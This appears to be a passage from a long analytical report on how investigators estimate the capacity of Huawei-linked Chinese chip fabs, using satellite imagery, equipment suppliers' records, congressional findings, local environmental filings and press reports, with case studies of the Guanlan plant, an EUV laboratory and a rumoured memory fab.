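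The companies in Guanlan have not published these figures, so the example below uses an imaginary fab measuring 200 by 150 metres, with assumed values meant to be plausible for a plant using 300 mm wafers.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | 30,000 m² | 30,000 m² |
| Share of footprint that is cleanroom | 40% | 70% |
| Cleanroom floors | 1 | 2 |
| Cleanroom area | 12,000 m² | 42,000 m² |
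| Wafer starts per m² per month | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Capacity, wafer starts per month | 6,000 | 63,000 |

Measurement error causes very little of the uncertainty. In an image with 50-centimetre pixels, misplacing every wall by one pixel changes the area by about 1 percent. In a free image with ten-metre pixels, the same error gives an area anywhere from 23,400 to 37,400 square metres. That range is wide, but much narrower than the range of the final estimate, where the high case is more than ten times the low one because of uncertainty about what happens inside the building.

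The three unknowns are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they are independent, combining the ratios between their high and low values (1.75, 2 and 3) on a logarithmic scale narrows the range to roughly 10,000 to 40,000 wafer starts a month. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. If the hypothetical fab made advanced processors, it could add anywhere from a sixth to two thirds to that 2026 capacity, and investigators could not tell from the satellite image how much.

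An investigator could try to narrow the range further by borrowing the ratio of output to cleanroom area from a fab that publishes both, but the ratio is only useful if the two fabs run similar processes. Advanced chips need more steps, so each wafer occupies the machines for longer and a fab can start fewer wafers in the same space. With an undisclosed fab, the process is one of the things the investigator is trying to find out.

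The table also leaves out the possibility that a fab has no capacity at all, since a finished building without machines may look much like a working fab from above. Even a correct figure for wafer starts would not give the number of usable chips. At the 80 Ascend chips per wafer and the success rates of 20 to 40 percent discussed earlier, 10,000 to 40,000 wafers a month would yield between 160,000 and 1.28 million working chips.

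The method is better at ruling out capacity claims that are too high. For example, it-daily reports an unconfirmed plan for a SwaySure memory fab with 140,000 wafer starts a month. Even on the most generous assumptions in the table, that output would require more than two buildings of 30,000 square metres each. If images of the finished site showed only one building of that size, either the plan had shrunk or the report was wrong.

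### A Huawei data centre that is easier to measure

Satellite images were far more useful for a different kind of Huawei site, a data centre campus in Inner Mongolia. The research group Epoch AI published an estimate for the campus in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images and identified the cooling equipment on and around the buildings. They used the type, size and number of the units to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity also gives a good idea of how much power the computers can draw. The estimate for the four buildings with dense cooling was 286 megawatts.

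Cottier and Bye needed information that satellites could not supply to convert power into computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a regularly updated page, multiplies the power figures by the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76 percent. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and an assumed four months between sale and installation, to work out which chips would be in the racks. They estimated that the three buildings already running held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

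The top of that interval is about four times the bottom, a spread similar to that of the narrower range for the imaginary fab. But Epoch's interval estimates working computing power in buildings known to be in use, while the fab's range only estimates wafers entering a building that might be empty.

The Horinger estimate is firmer mainly because the equipment that limits a data centre's output is visible from outside. Fabs also have cooling towers, but their heat output is hard to convert into a wafer count because power use per wafer varies by process. Epoch also didn't have to work out who owned the site. Huawei's documents describe the servers on the campus, and the local government announced when one of the buildings had passed its completion checks.

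The method still has a wide margin of error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes an Epoch estimate of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, a large AI data centre in Memphis. Its expected capacity, according to published information, was 300 megawatts. The true figure is probably within the estimated range.

Two of Epoch AI's observations bear directly on Guanlan. The first is that buildings that look alike can have quite different contents. The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but the northern zone has so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye think it is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The second is that satellite images can sometimes show whether a site is running. Epoch's analysts saw what looked like water vapour above cooling towers and coloured smears on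 the fans. The smears appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade shows up in several places. On 5 March 2026, one building still had a crane over it and no vapour. By 12 May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and Epoch counted it as operational.

Images this sharp might have partly resolved the conflicting reports about whether Huawei's Guanlan plant was running. Turning fans would show that the cleanroom was in use, but not that the plant was making chips, because a fab has to run its air and cooling systems while engineers are still installing machines.

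### Getting hold of the pictures

Commercial images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on the place, the resolution and the seller, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Before any minimum order, a picture of a five-square-kilometre site would cost between $75 and a couple of thousand dollars, which a newspaper or think tank can easily afford. Identifying most equipment at a data centre requires pixels of 50 centimetres or smaller, and making out the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels smaller than 30 centimetres. Google Earth offers older pictures for free, some of them sharp. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free ten-metre images of most places about every five days. These can show a newly cleared field or a very large new roof.

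High-resolution images are less regular, because the satellites that take them cover small areas at a time and clouds often block the view. Epoch AI had seven such images of Horinger, one of the most important data centres in China, and its timeline has nothing between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. If a fab received its first machines during a nine-month gap like that, an investigator might not be able to tell when.

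Archived satellite images are still useful for checking claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists compared free images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's press releases. The builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Investigators have fewer chances to catch such errors at Chinese fabs, because the owners make fewer announcements.

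According to the same analysis, satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. Price is one reason. Shenzhen covers about 2,000 square kilometres, so one set of images of the whole city would cost at least $30,000. At the same rate, a set covering all of China would cost at least $144 million, and the images would still need to be searched. Free images make an initial search cheaper, but at ten metres per pixel a new fab is hard to tell from a new warehouse. The Guanlan reporters had company names and people to talk to, so they did not have to search for a hidden fab.

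Investigators also depend on the companies that sell the images, and in 2026 the American government showed it could interrupt the supply. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Planet Labs delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days. In April it began withholding images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the company was complying with a US government request, which Planet said had gone to all satellite imagery providers. Vantor, another American company, had already imposed similar limits, which it described as its own policy.

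The restrictions later eased, though how far is unclear. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. In October, an American reseller wrote in Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly. Most had been in the Middle East, with some in Europe and North America. Yet a New York Times report from November, summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), described limits still in force across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. The House Intelligence Committee had also asked defence and intelligence officials for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts.

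None of these accounts mentions limits on images of China, and Epoch used a Vantor image of Horinger from August 2026. The US government has had little reason to hide Chinese chip plants, since publicity about them has generally supported its export controls. That could change if, for example, it wanted to keep quiet about a site it was watching or had made a deal with China. Planet and Vantor rely heavily on government contracts, as Abdel-Ghani notes, so they would find a request to withhold images hard to refuse. Investigators could still try Airbus in Europe, or settle for images with ten-metre pixels.

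## Records of chipmaking equipment purchases

Satellites cannot photograph the machines inside a fab, but the companies that sell those machines know what they delivered and to whom. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025, estimates that five of these companies have 80 to 85 percent of the world market. They are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Making a chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, and a Chinese fab working near the leading edge has to buy many of them from these five. It then needs their spare parts, software and repairs for years.

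The machines are also expensive enough to show up in national statistics and company accounts. ASML's average sale in 2024 was about $42 million. Even a fab registered under an obscure name can't easily buy hundreds of machines without anyone in the industry noticing.

### From a supplier's accounts to a buyer's name

An outside analyst can start with the equipment suppliers' accounts, which break down revenue by region. China accounted for 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36 percent of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). These totals include servicing as well as new machines, and some of the revenue comes from foreign-run fabs in China. Customs statistics show the type of machine and the country it came from, but they don't normally name the fab that will use it.

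To identify individual buyers, analysts ask salespeople, distributors and engineers which fabs are installing equipment, then list the fabs with an estimate of each one's purchases. They can check the estimates for publicly traded chipmakers, such as SMIC, because these companies publish their capital spending. PXW and SwaySure publish very little, so one way to estimate their purchases is to subtract those of better-known buyers from the total for China.

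Small errors in that subtraction can change the result a lot. Suppose foreign suppliers sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China and an analyst assigned $30.7 billion of it to well-known buyers, leaving $7.3 billion for the rest. If the well-known buyers had spent 10 percent less than that estimate, the remainder would be $3.1 billion higher, an increase of more than 40 percent.

The analyst must also decide which of the remaining buyers belong to Huawei, and equipment data can't settle that. A delivery record shows that a machine went to SiEn in Qingdao, for example, but not whether Huawei controls SiEn, which the company records also left unresolved.

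### The $7.3 billion estimate

In the best-known estimate of the network's purchases, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis calculated in October 2024 that Huawei's fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign wafer fabrication equipment that year, 27 percent more than in 2023 and up from effectively zero in 2022. They ranked the network as the world's fourth-largest buyer, or second only to TSMC if SMIC and CXMT were included. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

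The growth rate implies spending of about $5.7 billion in 2023, up from nothing a year earlier. This large increase fits the start of construction in Guanlan in 2022 and the reports that PXW would receive its machines in 2023.

The estimate for 2023 is more than the roughly $5.4 billion in total assets that Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, the owner of most of these fabs, had at the end of 2022. Either the estimate is too high or most of the money came from elsewhere, perhaps from the state support that the American trade group alleged.

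Patel and colleagues cite company reports and their own research for the figures, but they do not break down the $7.3 billion by fab in the text or explain how they calculated it. Part of the total was a forecast, because two months of 2024 remained. The ranking also counts several companies with different owners as one customer. Anyone who doubts that Huawei controls SiEn would have to exclude SiEn's purchases, which might lower the network's rank by a place or two.

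### From dollars to wafers

Dividing the spending by the cost of equipping a fab for 1,000 wafer starts per month gives a rough capacity:

capacity = spending ÷ cost per 1,000 monthly wafer starts × 1,000

Patel and colleagues don't give such a cost. The table uses three assumed values for the foreign equipment, for processes ranging from an older one such as 28 nm to one at about 7 nm. The values are round numbers for illustration, and a reader with better figures can redo the division.

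| Assumed cost per 1,000 wafer starts per month | Capacity from 2024 purchases ($7.3 billion) | Capacity from 2023 and 2024 purchases ($13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million (older process) | 91,000 | 163,000 |
| $150 million (intermediate) | 49,000 | 87,000 |
| $250 million (about 7 nm) | 29,000 | 52,000 |

If all the equipment from both years had gone into 7 nm production, the network could have supported about 52,000 wafer starts per month, more than the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025. It is very unlikely that all the equipment was used this way, because SwaySure makes memory and Pengjin makes power chips. Also, if a fab has plenty of etching machines but too few lithography machines, its output is limited by the lithography machines.

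CSIS's sources said that SiEn and Pensun passed tools on to SMIC. If they did, an analyst who estimated the network's capacity from its purchases and SMIC's capacity from its production would count those tools twice.

Estimates of Huawei's output are another reason to interpret the $7.3 billion cautiously. The House Select Committee on the CCP notes that US officials estimated Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. At the 16 to 32 working chips per wafer discussed earlier, that takes only about 500 to 1,000 wafer starts per month, or double that if each product contains two dies. Even the highest estimate the committee cites, 800,000 chips, would need fewer than 10,000 wafer starts per month. Phone processors and other products use wafers too, and AI chips also need special memory that China struggles to make. Still, the $7.3 billion measures only equipment purchases,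 which are a long way from delivered AI chips.

### The argument over tighter controls

Patel and colleagues published their estimate as part of a case for much stricter export controls. They argue that officials should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a machine is used once it is there. They want the US to update the Entity List every month and the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching restrictions.

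Their strongest option is to require a licence for foreign machines with any American content, instead of only those with more than 25 percent. They accept that this would anger allies, provoke China and encourage toolmakers to design machines without American parts, but they would still do it if AI is going to transform society in the next decade. A large estimate of Huawei's purchases helps their case, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong.

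The suppliers say that restrictions cause them to lose sales to foreign competitors and leave them with less to spend on research. Two California legislators supported them in a letter to the Commerce Department, warning that some companies risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues reply that the first two years of controls were among the American toolmakers' best ever. Applied Materials' chief executive told investors that trade rules had shut the company out of more than 10 percent of the Chinese market in 2023, but that it had still grown faster than the overall equipment market.

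The suppliers' argument about competition is stronger. Only Lam and Tokyo Electron can make a kind of low-temperature etching machine that advanced memory requires, so a ban on Lam alone would give Tokyo Electron the Chinese market. Patel and colleagues accept this, so they want the allies to act together.

### What the toolmakers gave Congress

Over 11 months, the House committee asked the five toolmakers for their own figures, and all cooperated. Its report found that China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024. That was 39 percent of their combined revenue and 66 percent more than it spent in 2022.

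The committee also obtained lists of each toolmaker's 30 largest customers in China from 2022 to 2024. Eight companies appeared on all five lists, and five of them were under some form of American restriction by the time of the report. These were SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC (China's main maker of flash memory), SwaySure, PXX and SiEn. PXW, which American firms had needed licences to supply since December 2022, appeared only on the lists from ASML and Tokyo Electron.

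This is the best public evidence that these fabs bought foreign equipment on a large scale, because it comes from the sellers, who reported these customers despite having a commercial reason to play them down. But the committee does not publish how much each fab bought, so nobody can add up the purchases and compare the total directly with the $7.3 billion.

The committee's report also gives two totals for several toolmakers: sales to companies that were restricted when they bought, and sales to companies that were restricted by about February 2025. The difference is roughly what the toolmakers sold to companies that the United States restricted after the sales.

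- For Lam, the shares were 7 and 59 percent of its Chinese revenue in 2024, a difference of about $3.3 billion.
- For ASML and Tokyo Electron together, they were 9 and 19 percent of worldwide revenue, a difference of about $4.7 billion.

Sales by three of the five toolmakers total about $8 billion. That includes sales to SwaySure, PXX and SiEn, which the US government listed in December 2024. It probably also includes sales to CXMT, a much bigger memory maker that the Pentagon added to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. The total leaves out PXW and all sales by Applied Materials and KLA. An estimate of $7.3 billion for the Huawei-linked fabs is therefore possible, but it could be billions of dollars too high or too low.

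Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suggests that Lam may have moved sales from restricted customers to substitutes that could still buy freely. That may be partly true, but CXMT was not a newly created substitute, and its growth could account for a good part of the increase.

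The committee also notes that it did not audit the data, that the companies' financial years cover different months, and that Applied Materials used a different definition of restricted customers. The committee's own figures conflict in one place. The American toolmakers' sales to already restricted companies fell by 56 percent from 2022 to 2024 according to the main text, but grew by 16 percent according to a footnote. The dollar figures support the main text. Some toolmakers told the committee that China's share had jumped because customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, which allowed the toolmakers to ship old Chinese orders. All five said they followed the law or had procedures to do so, but the committee did not investigate whether they had.

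The toolmakers' data showed the committee who had bought the machines but added almost nothing on Huawei's role. The committee writes that Huawei is "inextricably linked" with these fabs' operations, but it relied on existing public sources for who controlled the buyers. Its footnote cites the Financial Times' satellite investigation, a Bloomberg article and two Baidu pages.

The House Select Committee on the CCP covered equipment again in April 2026 in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report mainly about AI chips and models. It repeats the $38 billion figure and adds no new sales data from the toolmakers. It also gives China's share of ASML's DUV sales as 26 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2024, but in the earlier report those percentages counted units rather than revenue and covered only immersion machines, the more capable kind of DUV. The second report is more useful on what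 happens to machines after delivery.

### After the machines arrive

A supplier's records show where it delivered a machine, but the buyer may have moved it since. American officials can ask to inspect, but they need permission from the Chinese authorities. According to a letter from members of Congress that the April report quotes, visits can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the inspectors.

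Operating data from the machines could help investigators. Patel and colleagues write that all advanced chipmaking equipment sends some of this data to the manufacturer's support staff, but that Chinese security law forbids American companies from sharing it with foreign parties, so it is unclear how much anyone outside China could learn from it.

Stockpiling also makes purchases an unreliable measure of production, because Chinese fabs bought equipment early in expectation of tighter rules. The committee found that their orders for ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion machine suitable for 28 nm chips but also capable of 7 nm, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Some of those machines may have gone into storage rather than straight into use. By the first half of 2026, China's share of ASML's sales had dropped to about 16 percent. That could mean fewer new fabs, but it could also mean that Chinese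 companies were using up their stocks or that sales elsewhere had grown.

A fab can also have most of its equipment before officials learn what it is for. One example in the April report is Huali Microelectronics, a Shanghai chipmaker that, according to Reuters, was preparing a 7 nm line at an existing fab. At the time of the report, neither the United States nor its allies had restricted the fab, and its suppliers were unknown. The fab had never been hidden, so a supplier checking its address would have seen nothing unusual.

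ASML's sales figures would also omit upgrades made with parts and labour it did not sell. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs were improving older ASML machines with parts from the secondary market and engineers from other firms. The upgrades were good enough to keep 7 nm production going.

### When the supplier is Chinese

Foreign toolmakers' sales figures will become less useful as Chinese fabs buy more equipment at home. Chinese toolmakers had 14 percent of their domestic market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020, and 3.2 percent of the world market. These are the latest figures in the committee's October 2025 report, and the domestic share is probably higher now. Chinese companies have done much better in etching, deposition and cleaning than in lithography, so foreign lithography sales figures will probably stay useful for longer than those for other tools.

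SiCarrier is the most important supplier to track in Huawei's case, with affiliates that work on etching machines, lithography, optics and chemicals. The committee writes that SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary, but the Reuters headline it cites says only that the company was seeking the money. The Elec reported that one SwaySure fab uses only SiCarrier's tools. If that is true, an investigator relying on foreign suppliers' sales would have missed the entire plant.

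China has also started making its own lithography machines. Potkin reported for Reuters in July 2026, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna was leading production. The Information had reported the day before that a Shanghai company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. By comparison, ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, and 59 percent of them, or nearly 250, went to China. Potkin's source said the Chinese machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. They can't replace ASML's machines for now, but even a few would matter to an investigator looking for a single fab.

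Aishengna has a lot in common with the fabs. It was founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of capital and two state-owned shareholders, and it has no website. Potkin's source said it had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, the lithography affiliate of SiCarrier. Corporate and recruitment records show that the two companies share an address in Shanghai. Congress could ask ASML for its customer list but has no such leverage over Aishengna, so investigators would have to rely again on company registers and people willing to talk.

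### The EUV machine that may not exist

In June 2026 a dispute broke out over whether an ASML EUV machine was in China. Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told the company's leaders that one might be operating there. That would have been a serious breach of the export controls, because there is no real alternative to EUV for making the most advanced chips.

ASML denied the claim, telling Reuters that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The company said it knew the location of all its EUV machines, 314 in operation and 26 retired, and that none were in China (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*). In the statement Reuters quoted, the Dutch foreign ministry said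 it enforced its export rules very strictly but did not address the allegation.

American officials did not back up their suspicion in public. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that senior officials said anonymously that they had indications of bad faith by ASML, but refused to share evidence because it was too sensitive. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) noted in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that there was still no public evidence at the end of July.

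Lutnick's team and ASML may have been talking about different things. The Next Web reported that Lutnick's team believed ASML had shipped EUV-related components and transport equipment to China. ASML's denial covers parts specially designed for EUV machines, so it would not cover parts that also fit its older models. American officials may also have detected signs of the EUV prototype that Chinese engineers had reportedly built by December 2025. Both explanations are guesses, but either would fit the public facts even if no machine was smuggled.

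ASML's account is believable mainly because an EUV machine is hard to move and run in secret. It weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus. According to Gilli and colleagues, it needs constant adjustment, spare parts and software from ASML, which has about 10,000 support engineers working inside its customers' fabs. These engineers train for nearly a year before working on a machine alone.

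Regular production would also require supplies from other companies. Tokyo Electron makes practically all the machines that coat wafers for EUV, and a few Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals. A fab trying to run a stolen EUV machine would therefore have to deceive several suppliers for a long time. Taking one apart in a laboratory would be much easier because it wouldn't require most of these supplies. The 26 retired machines might be a better source for that laboratory, particularly if someone sold them for parts.

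A company that built all 340 of these large machines and still services most of them can feasibly keep track of them, which is partly why supplier monitoring is appealing as a treaty measure. But outsiders have only ASML's own count to rely on, and the American government has released nothing that would let them test its suspicion. ASML could settle much of the argument by letting an independent inspector check the serial number and location of every machine, including the retired ones. The inspection would not cover loose parts or the far larger number of DUV machines already in China, which SMIC has used to make Huawei's 7 nm chips.

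## Insiders, site visits and local reporting

A toolmaker's records usually end at delivery. The people who work with the machine know which chips it helps make, who the chips are for, and how many of them function. Local officials also know part of this because they have to approve a chip plant before construction starts, and some of their files are public.

Journalists can also visit a site, as the Financial Times did in Guanlan. From the fence, they can see whether shift buses arrive full and whether lorries deliver gas, which helps to tell a working plant from an empty one. But a visit is unlikely to reveal which process the plant uses or who its customer is. To find that out, investigators need someone who has been inside or a document the company had to write.

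### What fabs declare to local officials

Fabs use toxic gases and strong acids and discharge a lot of wastewater, so a company building one in China normally has to submit an environmental assessment first. Local governments publish many of these assessments. For example, 润西微电子's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2021) covers a power-chip plant in Chongqing for China Resources Microelectronics. It gives the builder's name, the street address and coordinates precise to about 30 centimetres. Its list of abbreviations includes buildings, such as the fab and its wastewater station, and manufacturing steps from lithography to ion implantation.

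Once the plant is running, the company submits another form to show that its pollution controls work. According to 润西微电子's *华润微电子12吋功率半导体晶圆生产线项目竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (2023), construction in Chongqing began in December 2021 and trial operation in December 2022. The fab was designed to make 30,000 wafers a month and was making 25,000 during the checks, which included on-site measurements in October 2023. By comparison, estimates from satellite measurements for the imaginary fab discussed earlier ranged from 6,000 to 63,000 wafers a month. The company reported the figures on the form itself, but it had no obvious reason to disguise them.

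Yandong Microelectronics, in Beijing, stated in its project's title that the equipment would be Chinese. 燕东微电子's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2021) describes a line based on "complete sets of domestic equipment", costing 7.5 billion yuan, with work planned from December 2021 to July 2025. The form lists the project as an expansion with zero land use. An investigator comparing satellite images might therefore have seen no new building, and foreign toolmakers' sales figures would not have included any equipment that really was Chinese.

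Companies that want to sell shares to the public disclose more. In May 2026 粤芯半导体 (2026), a Guangzhou contract chipmaker known in English as CanSemi, answered the Shenzhen stock exchange's questions about its planned listing. It reported that its two fabs had a capacity of 614,800 wafers in 2025, about 51,000 a month. They make chips at 180 to 55 nm, and the company plans to go down to 22 nm. The second fab should reach full output in the last quarter of 2026, and a third is to follow. CanSemi also listed the provincial and city plans that name its project as a priority. Such plans are useful to investigators because officials like to publicise large investments, often before there is anything to photograph.

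CanSemi withheld the name of one customer on which its forecasts partly depend, saying only that it had signed a long-term agreement to supply 55 nm logic chips to a "specific strategic customer". Nothing suggests that this customer is Huawei, and a 55 nm process is far too old for advanced AI processors. Still, the example shows that a fab can publish its process, capacity and schedule while keeping a customer secret.

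None of these three companies is on The Elec's list of chipmakers that Huawei allegedly controls. PXW and SwaySure would normally have had to submit the same environmental forms, and theirs could help settle whether the disputed plant in Guanlan makes memory or processors. The authorities may have kept them off the internet, though. Chinese rules allow exceptions for secret material, and some published forms have the cost and other details masked. A form also gives only the product the company declared. Local officials may know if the fab makes something else, particularly if the city owns it, but they have no reason to correct the form for foreign readers.

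Construction and equipment tenders help investigators follow a project's progress. A buyer that holds a public tender generally announces the winner, so the notice can show who is buying which machine and when. *中国半导体前沿月报* (2023), a newsletter from the Chinese consultancy 亚化咨询, advertised monthly tables of the equipment contracts fabs had awarded, along with equipment imports and maps of fab projects. A fab can stay out of such tables by buying privately or through an intermediary.

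### Engineers' careers as a clue

Hiring can reveal what a fab will make before it has any machines. EqualOcean reported that SwaySure had hired Sakamoto, the former Elpida president, by June 2022, three months after the company registered. Anyone who knew Sakamoto's career could guess that SwaySure would make memory, more than a year before the American trade group's warning about Huawei's fabs. According to Mellor, SwaySure confirmed this at the time, saying it would design and make DRAM for data centres and phones, with research teams in China and Japan. Three years later, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES was still looking to SwaySure's Japanese and Taiwanese veterans for clues to the company's plans.

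However, Sakamoto's arrival did not indicate who would buy the memory or who controlled SwaySure. A famous engineer may join a company for the money, and companies also hire for projects that later fail.

Job advertisements for less senior staff can provide similar clues. A fab looking for people with experience of immersion lithography is probably preparing a more advanced process than one that isn't. A sudden rise in vacancies may mean production is about to start. But companies that want to avoid attention can recruit through headhunters and former colleagues instead.

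### The EUV laboratory in Shenzhen

The best-concealed project investigators have uncovered was a laboratory, not a fab. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (mid-December 2025) revealed that engineers in a guarded compound in Shenzhen had finished building a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and was many times the size of ASML's machines, because attempts to match their size had failed. It was producing extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

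The builders were former ASML engineers who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The team included recently retired Chinese-born engineers, who had the knowledge but fewer professional ties to constrain them. One veteran engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and recognised former ASML colleagues inside the compound who were also using aliases. The recruits were told to use their false names at work, and nobody outside was supposed to know they were there.

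The project got parts by stripping older ASML machines and buying second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and tried to put them back together. A camera filmed each desk, and those who succeeded received a bonus. Huawei coordinated the companies and state institutes involved, which had thousands of engineers between them. Its employees on chip teams often slept on site during the working week. Those on more sensitive work had limited access to their phones, and teams did not know what the others were doing.

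Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the core of the story, but made clear how many supported each claim. It also looked for public documents on the same subjects.

| Claim | People behind it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype exists and produces EUV light | Two with knowledge of the project | None cited |
| Recruits worked under false identities | One familiar with a recruitment, and another who confirmed the false cards | None cited |
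| Huawei coordinates the effort | The same two and a third | None cited |
| An institute in Changchun got the light into the machine's optics | One | The institute's job advertisement for lithography researchers |
| Parts come from older ASML machines | Two | Auction listings for older ASML equipment, as late as October 2025 |
| Japanese parts under export restrictions are in the prototype | One of the two and an additional source | None cited |
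| China pays large bonuses to chip experts from abroad | None cited | Government policy documents |
| ASML's former head of light sources joined the effort | None cited | Eight EUV patents from the engineer's team in 18 months |

The documents are much better evidence for the background to the story than for the machine itself. Chinese institutes could have hired lithography experts and filed EUV patents whether or not a prototype was working in Shenzhen. For the machine, readers have to trust two people and the journalists who judged them credible. Reuters gave no address for the laboratory, and Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions.

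Satellite images and sales records would probably not have revealed the laboratory, and ASML's count of its EUV machines would not include one that someone else built from second-hand parts.

The project depended on knowledge that few engineers outside ASML had, so recruiters had to approach people beyond the compound, some of whom never joined. Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been contacting them since at least 2020. Aliases did little to hide identities among colleagues who already knew each other, and with thousands of engineers involved, someone was likely to talk eventually.

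The story still did not come out until most of a year after the engineers had finished the prototype, and about six years into the government's programme. The Changchun institute's job advertisement, posted in March 2025, pointed only to a general Chinese effort in lithography, which was no secret. ASML might have noticed where its former engineers were going, but European privacy laws limit how closely it can follow them. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) cited a prominent China watcher who suggested that the affair was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

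### A memory fab that spread from a post on X

The July 2026 reports of a Huawei and SwaySure memory fab in Shenzhen gave figures of 140,000 wafers a month and an initial 28 nm process. These figures were more exact than most of what Reuters had about the laboratory, but very little evidence supported them.

The story may have begun with a company filing. Marees, a user of a forum for computer enthusiasts, posted "This is from a 28 May filing" above a link to X in *Huawei to make its own (HBM) memory via (unofficial) subsidiary SwaySure*, without giving the filer or the year. The filing may be the source of a table entry that circulated on X and Mellor translated. According to the entry, SwaySure is headquartered in Longhua, a district of Shenzhen, and is building a 28 nm line, mainly for memory, with a planned capacity of 140,000 wafers a month. The translation does not mention Huawei.

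The ID number of each X post encodes the time of posting, so the posts can be dated. On 11 July an account called @SemiconductorsX described a partnership between Huawei, SwaySure and the government. Twelve minutes later, a different account published the post that Marees linked to. That evening Sohail (2026), in *Huawei Aims To Reduce The DRAM Supply Shortage*, wrote up the claim for the technology site Wccftech, with @SemiconductorsX as the only news source. Wccftech rated the rumour 55 percent, or "plausible", on its own scale and gave it one point out of five for corroboration.

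Two days later DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) repeated the figures, introducing them with a phrase meaning roughly "word has it". Li reported the plan in English for the same publication. On 15 July the analyst Dan Nystedt summarised the press reports on X, and the next day Mellor cited his post as part of the mounting evidence that Huawei was building memory fabs. The claim had gone from X to the press, back to X and into the press again without any new evidence. Mellor also linked to another analyst's post from May 2025, and the accompanying list of 11 fabs matches the one The Elec had published that year.

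Some later versions made the sourcing sound stronger. Amir also wrote of "mounting evidence", and it-daily attributed the plan to "semiconductor industry analysts". *Huawei построит завод по выпуску DRAM мощностью 140 тысяч пластин в месяц*, on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, said that Huawei itself had announced the fab. A more careful article by tbreak traced the details to the single X account and noted that neither the two companies nor the Chinese authorities had confirmed them.

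Some of the news was also old. The July reports said the project had recruited a former Elpida executive, presumably Sakamoto, who had joined SwaySure in 2022 and died in February 2024. Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* quotes the technology site XDA Developers, which noted that the 140,000-wafer figure was not new and that SwaySure's production line was already operating, according to public records. Longhua also contains Guanlan, so the supposedly new fab may be part of the complex the Financial Times had reported on a year earlier.

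The plan would be ambitious even if the report is right. XDA Developers cited estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting about 265,000 wafers a month, and SwaySure would have to reach more than half that number. Analysts on X thought Huawei wanted the fab for the high-bandwidth memory that its AI chips need. A 28 nm process is old for memory and would suit that purpose poorly, at least at first.

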